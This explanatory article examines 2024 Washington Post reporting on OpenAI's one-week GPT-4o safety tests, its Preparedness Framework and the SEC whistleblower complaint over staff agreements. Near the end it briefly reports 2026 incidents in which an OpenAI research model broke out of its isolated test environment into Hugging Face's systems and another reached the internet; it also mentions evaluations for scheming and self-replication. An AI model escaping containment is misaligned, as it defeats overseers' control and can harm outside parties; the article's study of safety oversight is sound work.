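# Nitasha Tiku's 2024 reporting on OpenAI's safety testing and whistleblowers

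## The stories and the events at OpenAI that led to them

On 12 July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had compressed safety testing of its new model GPT-4o (GPT-4 Omni) into a single week to meet a launch date. The next day the paper reported that whistleblowers had complained to the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), that OpenAI's staff agreements illegally kept employees from warning regulators about the risks of its technology. Nitasha Tiku was one of the reporters on both stories. Her earlier work on AI includes *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* (2022), about Blake Lemoine and the chatbot LaMDA. She covered Silicon Valley's culture for the Post from 2019 until the paper laid her off in February 2026 (Roush, *Tiku among the Washington Post layoffs*, 2026).

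Tiku wrote both July stories with Cat Zakrzewski and Pranshu Verma, then a technology reporter for the Post. She and Verma had already written a story on 4 June about an open letter from AI workers. eDiscovery Today (2024), a blog on legal technology, lists the reporters of the 13 July story as Verma, Zakrzewski and Tiku, in that order. Senator Chuck Grassley (2024), an Iowa Republican, cited both July stories in a letter to OpenAI as the work of "Pranshu Verma, et al". The shared bylines do not show who got which interview or wrote which line, so no sentence in these stories should be credited to Tiku in particular. The same three reporters also covered a letter that five senators sent OpenAI on 22 July, according to eDiscovery Today's *Senators Have Demanded OpenAI Discuss Its Safety Efforts* (2024).

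| Date (2024) | Byline | Main claim | Kind of source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 June | Verma, Tiku | Current and former AI workers warn of grave risks and say that confidentiality agreements keep them from speaking | A public letter |
| 12 July | Verma, Tiku, Zakrzewski | OpenAI compressed the safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a May launch date | Anonymous insiders, plus a company representative |
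| 13 July | Verma, Zakrzewski, Tiku | Whistleblowers told the SEC that OpenAI's agreements illegally kept staff from warning regulators | A letter supplied by Grassley's office |

The evidence behind the three stories varies widely in quality. Anyone can read the June letter in full and count its signers. For the 12 July story, which the Sun Journal in Maine reprinted, three people familiar with the testing spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation. Their accounts alone would be weak evidence, but a representative of OpenAI's Preparedness team, which ran the tests, also talked to the reporters. The representative confirmed that the testing took a single week but maintained that this was enough.

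The 13 July story, The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024), is based on the whistleblowers' letter to the SEC. The Post reported that it got a copy from Grassley's office. The office also gave a copy to the Associated Press, according to the agency's report on ABC News, *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, so there is no real doubt that the letter exists. But the letter is one side's account of what the contracts contain and what the law forbids, and the contracts themselves would be better evidence.

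### What OpenAI had promised

The 12 July story opens with the voluntary commitments on safety testing and transparency that OpenAI and other AI companies made to the Biden administration in the summer of 2023. More than a dozen companies eventually signed up, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Nvidia and Palantir, and the White House said the pledge would hold until similar regulation came into force. President Biden issued an executive order on AI that October but said Congress also needed to pass new laws. In July 2024, the Post's reporters described American AI companies as still working largely in a legal vacuum.

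This left the companies to set their own standards and, for the most part, to judge whether they had met them. Andrew Strait, a former Google DeepMind researcher then at the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, told the reporters that outsiders had "no meaningful assurances that internal policies are being faithfully followed". If Strait was right, only a company's employees could tell whether it had kept its promises.

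In October 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the new Preparedness team on X and promised "quantitative, evidence-based work". In December the company published the Preparedness Framework, its own rules for testing models for catastrophic risk before release. OpenAI (2025) has since called the framework "a living document" that guides the safe deployment of its most advanced models. The framework turned a general promise of care into a procedure with a required result. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), the company can deploy only models that score "medium" or below once safeguards are in place. GPT-4o was the first big chance to apply the procedure, which is largely why complaints about haste at this launch were more serious than ordinary complaints about a deadline.

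OpenAI used "catastrophic risk" to mean an incident that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or the severe harm or death of many people. In the Sun Journal text, the Post's reporters attribute the term's popularity to an influential faction in the AI field that fears trying to build machines as smart as humans might disempower or destroy humanity. They add that many AI researchers consider these existential risks speculative and a distraction from more pressing harms. OpenAI had a long-standing division for more immediate harms, such as racial bias and misinformation.

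The reporters did not take a side in this dispute, and the charge against OpenAI hardly depends on who is right. The company's definition covers disasters far short of extinction, such as an attack with a bioweapon made with a chatbot's help. Someone who thinks talk of extinction is silly can also still ask whether a company followed its own rules. The dispute matters more for judging how much danger a hurried test created. Even the employees who complained made only modest claims about that danger, since they had expected GPT-4o to pass, according to the reporters.

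### The departures of May 2024

OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. The next day it announced the resignation of Ilya Sutskever, one of its founders. Jan Leike resigned within days. The two had led the Superalignment team, which OpenAI had set up in July 2023 to prevent existential risks from AI systems far more advanced than those of the time. The company then spread the team's work across other departments. Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

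Both resignations came close to the launch, but Sutskever's seems unlikely to have been a protest against it. As a board member, he voted to remove Altman in November 2023, quickly recanted, and had been absent from the company since Altman's return. His reasons for leaving probably predated the testing of GPT-4o by months.

Leike's complaint was at least partly about resources. Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the company had never delivered the computing power it had promised for work on the most dangerous kind of AI. William Saunders, a researcher who had left OpenAI that February, later gave the Senate a similar account in his *Written Testimony* (2024), saying that the leaders of the Superalignment team and many of its key researchers resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed". Neither Leike nor Sutskever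 led the Preparedness team, which ran the tests described in the July story. Their departures are therefore weak evidence about what happened in the week of the tests, though they are decent evidence of a wider quarrel over priorities at OpenAI.

That quarrel went back at least to Altman's brief removal. Helen Toner, who was on the board at the time, said on a podcast in May 2024 that Altman had given directors "inaccurate information about the small number of formal safety processes" at the company. Verma and Tiku quoted her in their June story, which Stars and Stripes also carried. But Casey Newton recalled in Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* that the vast majority of employees threatened to quit unless Altman came back, and that a more commercial OpenAI promised to make their equity worth millions of dollars.

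### The exit agreements

The next story also centred on this equity. In the week of the resignations, Piper (2024) reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, for the news site Vox, on the agreement that OpenAI presented to departing employees. The agreement contained two different restrictions on speech, which are easy to confuse, and the July stories are hard to understand without distinguishing them.

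A nondisclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract term that forbids sharing a company's confidential information. An engineer who has signed one may not, for example, give a reporter the unpublished results of a safety test. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticising the company, even with public information. An engineer bound by one could not post that the company is careless, even if every fact in the post came from a newspaper. The law limits both terms by shielding people from punishment for protected disclosures, which are reports of wrongdoing. For example, an employer may not fire an accountant for telling the SEC that it has lied to investors.

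OpenAI's exit agreement had an NDA and a non-disparagement clause. Piper wrote, in a passage that the software developer Simon Willison copied to his blog, that the agreement barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and that even acknowledging the NDA's existence violated it. People who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned. Piper wrote that this equity was likely worth millions of dollars.

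Altman replied on 18 May in a post that Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduced. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. He conceded that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, said he had not known of it, and called himself "genuinely embarrassed". Altman seemed to give too much weight to the fact that the company never used the provision, since a threat to take millions of dollars can keep people quiet even if no one carries it out.

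In August, Altman wrote that OpenAI had voided the non-disparagement terms for current and former employees in May, along with its right to cancel their equity, the Press Herald reported. This did not remove their separate duty of confidentiality. A former employee could now call OpenAI reckless in public, but it was still risky to disclose the internal details that might prove it.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

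On 4 June 2024 thirteen people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the open letter that Verma and Tiku covered in *AI employees warn of technology's dangers, call for sweeping company changes* (2024). Eleven of the signers worked or had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. All four current OpenAI employees and two former ones stayed anonymous. The other five former OpenAI employees and both DeepMind signers gave their names. Verma and Tiku wrote that the signers included current and former employees of Anthropic, which overstates the connection, since the only signer linked to Anthropic was Neel Nanda, a DeepMind researcher who used to work there. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

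The signers argued that AI companies knew a great deal about what their systems could do and how well their safeguards worked, but had only weak duties to tell governments and none to tell the public. The companies also had a financial incentive to avoid effective oversight. Until governments provided that oversight, the signers said, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, yet their confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies themselves. Whistleblower law did not protect them enough because it focused on illegal activity, and many of the risks were not yet regulated. An engineer who reported that a model needed three more weeks of testing might have no legal protection, since releasing it early might not be illegal.

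They asked AI companies to commit to four things:

1. to make and enforce no agreement that bans criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by holding back vested economic benefits;
2. to set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation;
3. to let employees raise such concerns in public too, so long as trade secrets stay protected;
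4. not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The first demand seems to respond directly to the Vox report. The fourth goes furthest because it would excuse some breaches of an NDA, but the signers qualified it. They accepted that employees should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and should first try an adequate anonymous channel once one existed. Platformer noted that OpenAI had a hotline where staff could raise concerns anonymously. A company hotline only partly meets the second demand, because the signers also wanted a way to reach regulators and an independent body. OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the Post that the company agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial".

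The letter described no specific incident. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the signers, told Verma and Tiku that he had left OpenAI because he "lost hope that they would act responsibly", a judgment about character that gives an outsider little to check. Newton complained in Platformer that the charges were thin. He found only one specific complaint from Kokotajlo, in a New York Times article, that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. Newton acknowledged that the signers' agreements might be why they offered so little. That is plausible, though it is also possible that they had little to tell.

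Five weeks later, the 12 July story described a specific case, with a date, a model and partial confirmation from inside the company. Grassley wrote in his letter to OpenAI that, according to the article, the testing incident had prompted employees to speak out. In the Sun Journal text, the reporters mention the open letter, which they call "cryptic", right after the employees' dismay over the tests, but they never write that one led to the other, and the letter's signers did not mention GPT-4o. The whistleblowers filed their SEC complaint around the same time, in June, according to The Washington Post. Because they have kept their names secret, outsiders cannot tell whether any of them also signed the open letter.

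## Was the safety testing of GPT-4o rushed?

The 12 July story, *OpenAI Promised to Make its AI Safe* (2024), had the line "Employees say it 'failed' its first test" below its headline. The word "failed" came from one anonymous insider, who told the reporters that "we basically failed at the process". The insider was criticizing how OpenAI ran the tests, which GPT-4o passed.

"Rushed" could mean that OpenAI compressed the schedule, dropped or weakened some tests, broke a public commitment, or released an unsafe model. The evidence that OpenAI compressed the schedule is close to conclusive, but the Post's reporters never claimed that the model was unsafe.

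### The weeks before the launch

Most of the story's details came from the anonymous representative of the Preparedness team, who largely defended the company. The timeline below follows the text in the Sun Journal.

| When (2024) | What happened | Who told the reporters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April | The representative sees that time will be tight and talks with company leaders, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. They agree on a fallback plan | The representative |
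| A few weeks before the launch | The team begins dry runs and books human evaluators in several cities | The representative |
| Before the tests | The team warns the Safety Advisory Group that it will have limited time to analyse the results | The representative |
| Before the tests | OpenAI invites staff to a launch party at one of its San Francisco offices | Apparently the anonymous insiders, one of whom complained about it |
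| Shortly before the launch | The team runs the tests in a single week | The representative, who confirmed the complaint |

Nobody else in the story confirmed the April talk or the fallback plan. The representative had an interest in showing that his team had prepared well. But he also volunteered unflattering details, such as the warning to the advisory group, which makes the rest of his account more believable.

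OpenAI's fallback plan was to launch an earlier iteration of GPT-4o that the team had already tested if the new tests turned up anything alarming. This let the company act on a bad result without missing its launch date. It also suggests that the leaders treated the date as more or less fixed but were willing to change which version they released.

The plan somewhat weakens the insider's complaint that OpenAI had planned the party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". With a tested version in reserve, the company had some reason to expect that it would launch some version of GPT-4o whatever the last tests found. A party is also easy to cancel. The early invitations are therefore little evidence of the quality of the tests, though they understandably annoyed people who thought the tests should decide whether to launch.

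The reporters' statement that the invitations went out "even before testing began on the model" needs some qualification. In the GPT-4o system card, its public report on the model's abilities and risks, OpenAI wrote that it ran the Preparedness tests throughout training, with "a final sweep before model launch". External red teamers, recruited to provoke harmful behaviour from the model, had worked with early versions since the beginning of March. The single week of testing was therefore probably the final sweep, and probably only the finished model was still untested when the invitations went out.

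### Whether OpenAI weakened the tests

OpenAI hardly disputed that time was short. The representative said the timing had been "squeezed" and that the company was "rethinking our whole way of doing it". Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, acknowledged that the launch had been "stressful for our teams". But she said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process", and the representative did not think his team had skimped on the tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* summarized him as acknowledging that the team had done all the testing, but on a compressed timeline.

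None of the insiders the reporters quoted named a test that the team had skipped. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, had described on a podcast a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a shipping date. But he had resigned in February, so he could not have watched these tests from inside the company. The Wall Street Journal returned to the subject on 27 September 2024 in a long account of turmoil at OpenAI. According to Slashdot's summary, *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart*, employees told the newspaper of rushed product launches and inadequate safety testing. The complaint as summarized is consistent with the Post's account, but it is too general to establish what happened to any particular test of GPT-4o.

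A team can complete every test on its list and still do worse work for lack of time. Money can speed up some of the work. OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars to have evaluators ready in different cities so that many people could question the model at once. But extra evaluators are not much help when a model does unexpectedly well on a set of biology questions and someone has to find out why, perhaps with new questions.

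The same goes for the Safety Advisory Group, which receives the scores and advises OpenAI's leaders on whether to change anything. The representative said the group's members had limited time, but not how many hours or days. If haste did any damage, it was most likely in this review. There is fairly good evidence that OpenAI left too little time to think about the results, but no good evidence that it dropped tests.

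### What the framework required

Whether OpenAI also broke a promise depends on the wording of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). The framework covers four categories of risk:

- cybersecurity;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats;
- persuasion;
- model autonomy, which includes a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself or improve itself.

In each category a model can score low, medium, high or critical. For persuasion, a low score means the model can produce material about as convincing as a low-quality article. A medium score means it matches typical human writing, such as an op-ed from a reputable newspaper. A model that scores high would be as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", and one that scores critical could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest.

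The Preparedness team scores a model before and after mitigations, which are safeguards such as training it to refuse dangerous requests. The model's overall score is its highest score in any category. OpenAI can release a model only if its score after mitigations is medium or below, and can develop it further only if that score is high or below.

OpenAI also promised to run the tests before, during and after training, often enough to notice any significant change in what a model could do, including whenever effective compute had more than doubled since the last version tested. Effective compute is roughly the amount of computation used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in training methods.

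The framework sets no minimum time for testing or for the Safety Advisory Group's review. OpenAI's leaders could decide without the group, which in the company's words "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", though the board of directors could reverse their decision. A week of tests and a hurried review therefore broke no explicit rule, but they fitted badly with the framework's language about science and rigour.

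Zach Stein-Perlman, who had written about the framework when it came out, made a more careful case against OpenAI after the Post's story. He thought that rushing tests of the final model was not necessarily a serious problem, because a little more training is unlikely to push a model over the danger threshold if a recent version tested far enough below it. Anthropic's equivalent policy relied on this kind of safety buffer between rounds of tests.

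Stein-Perlman read OpenAI's framework as meant to ensure safety by testing the final model, and therefore as a promise to test that model well. He acknowledged that OpenAI had explicitly committed to testing at every doubling of effective compute, and had perhaps only strongly suggested that it would test every final model. He thought this distinction was mostly moot here, since OpenAI claimed to have evaluated GPT-4o itself. The words "after training" in the framework favour his first reading, but they don't specify how thorough the last round of testing has to be.

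His point about the buffer seems right, and the fallback version strengthens it, because the team already had results for a model closely related to the final one. How useful those results are depends on what OpenAI changed in between. Developers adjust a model's behaviour considerably in the last stages of training, so two versions that share most of their training can still differ in what they will do for a user. Testing the final model directly avoids this uncertainty.

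Stein-Perlman was more troubled by what OpenAI had not published. At launch, the company said only that GPT-4o did not score above medium in any category. It did not release the scorecard, a table of scores by category, or the evaluations behind it. He thought the framework explicitly promised the scorecard and strongly suggested that OpenAI would publish the evaluations. He also thought that not publishing the evaluations breached the White House commitments.

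He probably overstated the case a little on the scorecard. OpenAI wrote that it would "maintain" a frequently updated scorecard and put a template for one in a public document, but it gave no publication date and explicitly promised access to reports and decisions only to the board and people within OpenAI. Most readers would still have taken this as a promise to publish, and OpenAI published no scorecard for three months after the launch.

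Stein-Perlman had already called the rules "clearly underspecified" in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, because all the evaluations in OpenAI's document were only illustrative. The Sun Journal story mentions that the framework calls for evaluators with post-doctoral training in biology, but they appear only in a sample scorecard, with an X where each result would go. The rules are flawed because they are so loose that it is hard to prove a company has broken them.

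### What OpenAI published in August

OpenAI released the system card on 8 August 2024, nearly three months after the launch and four weeks after the Post's story. The Safety Advisory Group had recommended rating GPT-4o, before mitigations, as borderline medium for persuasion and low for everything else. That made the model medium overall, which the framework allows.

The persuasion result was the most borderline. OpenAI measured how much people's opinions on political topics changed after they read articles by GPT-4o or talked with it as a chatbot, and compared this with the effect of articles by professional human writers. The model was no more persuasive than the writers overall, but it was more persuasive in three of twelve cases. This put its text marginally into the medium risk category under thresholds OpenAI had set in advance.

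GPT-4o's voice scored low on persuasion. In a study of more than 3,800 people in US states without a close Senate race, its audio clips changed opinions 78% as much as human recordings did, and its conversations changed them 65% as much as conversations with a person. Both effects had almost disappeared when OpenAI surveyed the participants again a week later.

That follow-up means the voice study cannot have fitted into the single week of tests. It did not need to, because OpenAI at first released GPT-4o without voice output. Held had referred to this when she said the company held back some features to continue its safety work. The text study matters more, but OpenAI gave no date for it, so an outsider cannot tell whether the Safety Advisory Group had the borderline score in May. The launch statement that no score was *above* medium would have been true either way.

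The other results were further from any limit. GPT-4o had ten attempts at each of 172 hacking exercises and solved 19% of those at high-school level, none at college level and 1% at professional level. It failed all 100 trials of tasks testing whether it could copy itself and acquire resources on its own, although it completed some of the steps.

Two outside organisations, METR and Apollo Research, also tested the model, but only after OpenAI had released the text version. METR ran it on 86 tasks in areas such as software engineering and cybersecurity, and did not find a significant improvement over GPT-4, the previous generation. Apollo Research thought GPT-4o was unlikely to be capable of "catastrophic scheming", meaning deceiving its overseers with disastrous results.

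This evidence makes it very unlikely that OpenAI released a model that was unsafe by its own standard. GPT-4o would have failed only if it had been rated high risk in some category, and it barely reached medium in one. The employees who complained had expected it to pass. Most of the results are OpenAI's own, and rushed testers may miss abilities that more patient ones would find, but METR's finding is some evidence against that error, at least for autonomy.

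The standard was also narrow, because none of the four categories covers emotional reliance. In the same document, OpenAI described early users whose language suggested they were forming a bond with the model, and said it would study emotional reliance further. Another month of Preparedness tests would probably not have helped with this kind of harm.

### The testimony of 2026

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which accused the company of abandoning its charitable mission, put some of its former staff under oath in May 2026. Murati was the most promising witness, since she had agreed to the fallback plan. In recorded testimony reported in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), she said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth,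 she answered "no". The questioning concerned the period before Altman's brief removal in November 2023, so the model was almost certainly not GPT-4o.

Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee whom Musk's lawyers called, testified the same week, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Her example also involved an older model. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026) reports that Microsoft deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. This supports the complaint that Daniel Kokotajlo made in 2024 and Microsoft denied. Campbell said that the model posed no great risk but that OpenAI needed to "set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful".

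Her reasoning applies equally to GPT-4o, but neither witness described the week of tests in 2024 in these reports. Their evidence makes it more believable that OpenAI sometimes treated safety reviews as optional, but it doesn't resolve the dispute over GPT-4o's testing. The jury rejected Musk's suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but its verdict was not a finding about safety tests.

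### The promise of more time

Held told the Post that OpenAI had committed to allocating more time for the process in future. But nine months later, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025), the Financial Times reported that the company now gave safety testing just days, where it had once allowed months. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) noted that the newspaper's sources were eight people familiar with the matter, who also described less thorough tests with fewer resources.

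The two newspapers may have measured slightly different things. The Post's one-week figure covered only the Preparedness tests, while the Financial Times wrote about both staff and outside groups that assess OpenAI's models. Even so, if OpenAI had given its testers more time after GPT-4o, it should not have faced this complaint from eight people a year later. Asked about the report, an OpenAI spokesperson referred the publication Obsolete to the newly updated Preparedness Framework, according to *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. A former employee told Obsolete that even inside the company, "I could never really tell what we had promised".

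OpenAI's April 2025 update to its *Preparedness Framework* did little to protect testing time. The framework concentrates on high and critical capabilities and the safeguards they require, and the company's leaders can still approve or reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. A September 2025 critique, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, argued that the framework does not require any evaluations, though it requests them for some risks, and that it lets the chief executive decide who runs them, what resources they get and whether they happen at all. If that reading is correct, a chief executive could allow three days for the tests without breaking the framework's rules.

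OpenAI did become more open about results. OpenAI (2024) published scorecard ratings for o1, its next major model, in a system card that December.

A security failure led to larger changes in 2026. In July one of OpenAI's research models broke out of its isolated test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The next month OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the critical level for cybersecurity. By then the company was rewriting the framework, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

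On 18 November OpenAI set out its new practice in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes the procedure in detail. A model now moves from isolated research to use by OpenAI's staff and then to the public, with a safety review before each move. Before a public release the company runs further safety evaluations and reviews any alarms the model set off while staff were using it. It publishes a system card for its most advanced models, and outside organisations test the most capable ones.

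This is a clear improvement on the spring of 2024, when the team planned to start its tests "the moment we have the model" and the launch date was already close. A period of staff use makes such a tight schedule harder to repeat. OpenAI has also shown that it will accept some delay. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after one of them reached the internet through a gap in its isolation. But the requirements 日本時事新聞 reported are reviews and tests, not a minimum number of days, so a determined executive could probably still rush them.

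Outsiders are at least better placed to notice if that happens. Two days earlier, OpenAI had announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations would examine its models and safeguards from inside.

A fixed waiting period would address the problem more directly. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposed that developers file a fingerprint of each new model version with an auditor, then wait at least ten days, and eventually perhaps ninety, before using it for anything except safety tests. GPT-4o's single week of testing would have fallen short of the ten-day minimum, unless the auditor had accepted the earlier iteration as similar enough to count the waiting period from that version.

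## Did OpenAI's agreements illegally silence staff?

The 13 July story is about a complaint that the whistleblowers' lawyers filed with the SEC in June 2024, with copies of OpenAI's agreements attached. On 1 July one of the lawyers, Stephen Kohn, sent the SEC's chairman, Gary Gensler, a seven-page follow-up letter asking for an immediate investigation. Kohn's firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, called the letter leaked, but Grassley's office, which gave it to the Post, said whistleblowers had supplied it, according to Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs* (2024). Outsiders have never seen the complaint or its exhibits, which stayed confidential to protect the investigation and the clients' identities, as the firm explained in *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024).

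It isn't clear how many people complained. The Post wrote of "whistleblowers" and quoted one of them anonymously, while *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* says only that the firm acted for "one or more employees or former employees". The complaint was broader than the letter. Kohn wanted the SEC to investigate both the agreements and any misconduct the agreements might have scared employees out of reporting, but he did not say publicly what that misconduct was.

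Kohn is very unlikely to have invented the agreements' terms, since he had given the SEC the documents, which it could use to check his account. But he had a strong incentive to describe the terms as unfavorably as possible.

### What Rule 21F-17(a) forbids

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created a programme to encourage people to report financial wrongdoing to the SEC. People whose original information leads to a successful case receive a share of the penalty, called a whistleblower award. The programme also forbids employers to retaliate against people who give the SEC information about possible securities violations (SEC, 2011).

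One of those rules, Rule 21F-17(a), bars anyone, including a company, from taking "any action to impede an individual" from communicating directly with the SEC's staff about a possible securities law violation. The full text, in eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, expressly includes enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement, with an exception for some information about a lawyer's work for a client.

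The SEC's rule could apply to OpenAI even though its shares did not trade on a stock exchange. Private companies also sell securities when they raise money, and they can deceive their investors. The SEC (2023) had already applied the rule to Monolith Resources, a privately held energy and technology company in Nebraska. Monolith had only 236 employees, according to *Think Because You Are a Private Company*, a law firm's alert about the case.

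In *Does The SEC's Jurisdiction Really Extend To Any Person?*, the lawyer Keith Paul Bishop expressed unease that the rule's words "no person" could seemingly apply to anyone. Courts have had little chance to address his concern because companies usually settle. *SEC enforcement actions under exchange act rule 21F-17* reviews settlements since 2015, and Kohn's precedents are settlements too. They show how the SEC interprets the rule, but a judge might disagree. Still, Bishop's doubt doesn't help OpenAI much, since a company that has taken billions of dollars from investors is an obvious subject for a securities regulator.

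### The four alleged violations

Kohn listed four violations in the letter and cited earlier SEC cases for each.

| Alleged term in OpenAI's agreements | How it could discourage a report to the SEC | Main precedents cited |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-disparagement clauses with no exemption for reporting securities violations to the SEC | Accusing a company of fraud is also a way of criticising it | Brink's (2022) |
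| A duty to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities | The employee has to reveal the report to the company it accuses | KBR (2015), BlueLinx (2016) |
| Secrecy about the agreements themselves | The employee may not show the SEC an illegal contract | J.P. Morgan Securities (2024) |
| A waiver of whistleblower awards | The employee takes the same risks for no reward | BlueLinx (2016), Gaia (2023) |

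The consent requirement is probably the most serious of the four. An employee who must ask permission to report a fraud can no longer do so anonymously, and the people who decide may have committed it. KBR, an engineering company, was the first company the SEC punished under the rule. In its settlement, it agreed to tell employees that they did not need its top lawyer's permission to contact a government agency. Kohn knew this precedent well because his firm had brought the case, which ended in a $130,000 penalty, according to KKC's *Rule 21F-17 Violations*.

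The award waiver leaves people free to speak, but the SEC has treated a similar waiver as a violation. It fined Monolith $225,000, according to Legal Dive, a news site for company lawyers. Monolith's agreements told departing staff that they could file a claim with any government agency and take part in any case that followed, but made them give up the right to any money from it. The reasoning behind the fine is that reporting an employer can end a career, and many people would not risk it without some prospect of compensation.

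J.P. Morgan's $18 million penalty is less comparable because, as Law360 noted, it concerned agreements with the bank's clients, so it is limited evidence of what an employer may ask of staff. But the bank had told clients to keep even the existence of the agreement confidential, and Vox had reported that OpenAI's exit agreement required much the same of departing employees, so the SEC could reasonably object to both for the same reason.

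The letter also complained that the agreements required employees to notify OpenAI of their communications with government regulators, Nicodemus reported in Compliance Week (*Employees accuse OpenAI of illegal NDAs blocking whistleblower rights*). Kohn's list does not include this complaint as a separate item. The video game company Activision Blizzard had used a similar requirement in its separation agreements. In 2023, it agreed to pay $35 million in a settlement that covered this requirement, Law360 reported.

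Kohn asked the SEC to do four things:

- make OpenAI hand over every employment, severance and investor agreement that contained an NDA;
- make it tell all past and current employees about the violations, and about their right to report to the SEC confidentially and anonymously;
- fine it for each improper agreement, to the extent the agency thought appropriate;
- direct it to undo the "chilling effect" of its past practices.

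The second of these would probably have mattered most to staff. A fine goes to the government, and perhaps partly to the whistleblower, but someone who left OpenAI in 2022 and still believes the old contract binds them would learn nothing from it.

The letter also cited President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which Kohn read as requiring the SEC to act. This was the weakest part of his argument, because the order told agencies to use their existing powers and did not make lawful contracts unlawful. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but that does not affect the charge under Rule 21F-17(a).

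### Which disclosures the rule protects

The Post's headline, as Grassley cited it, was "OpenAI illegally barred staff from airing safety risks, whistleblowers say". Rule 21F-17(a) does not cover safety risks as such. If an OpenAI engineer believes the company rushed a new model's safety tests, whether the rule protects the engineer depends on what the company told investors and whom the engineer tells.

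**The engineer tells the SEC that OpenAI misled investors about the tests**, perhaps by claiming to have completed some that it had skipped. The rule exists for reports like this. It covers a "possible" violation, so the engineer does not have to prove fraud first. OpenAI could not lawfully require the engineer to ask for its consent or punish the engineer for reporting. The engineer might also receive an award if the SEC used the information to win a large enough case.

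**The engineer tells a federal agency that the tests were hasty, though OpenAI broke no law.** The rule does not protect this report. A report to the Commerce Department is not a communication with the SEC's staff, and a report to the SEC would still not concern a securities violation. *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs*, in Whistleblower Network News, says Kohn's side also invoked other laws, including the Defend Trade Secrets Act. That act protects people who confidentially give a trade secret to any government official, whatever law they think someone broke. But it too requires a suspected violation, and here there is none. The signers of the June open letter had complained of this gap.

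The rule doesn't protect the engineer for telling a newspaper either, even if the engineer has evidence of fraud, because a reporter is not a member of the SEC's staff. Going to a reporter can also be a poor way to seek a whistleblower award. Law360's *DC Circ. Upholds SEC Denial Of Whistleblower Award* describes a man who told a journalist about a possible foreign bribery scheme but took the same information to the SEC only when its investigation was well under way. A federal appeals court agreed with the SEC that he was not entitled to an award.

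The first two cases can overlap. OpenAI had published a framework that promised careful testing, and investors may have relied on it or on similar private assurances. If so, an engineer who reported hasty tests might be reporting a possible securities violation without thinking of it that way. A lawyer would want to see what the company had told its investors before deciding.

A contract can also break the rule even if nobody has a securities violation to report. If OpenAI required staff to get consent before disclosing anything to federal authorities, that requirement covered reports to the SEC, and the SEC could punish the company for it. But the rule would still not protect an engineer who complained about hasty but lawful testing. So even if Kohn is right that the agreements were illegal, fixing them would leave most warnings about AI safety unprotected.

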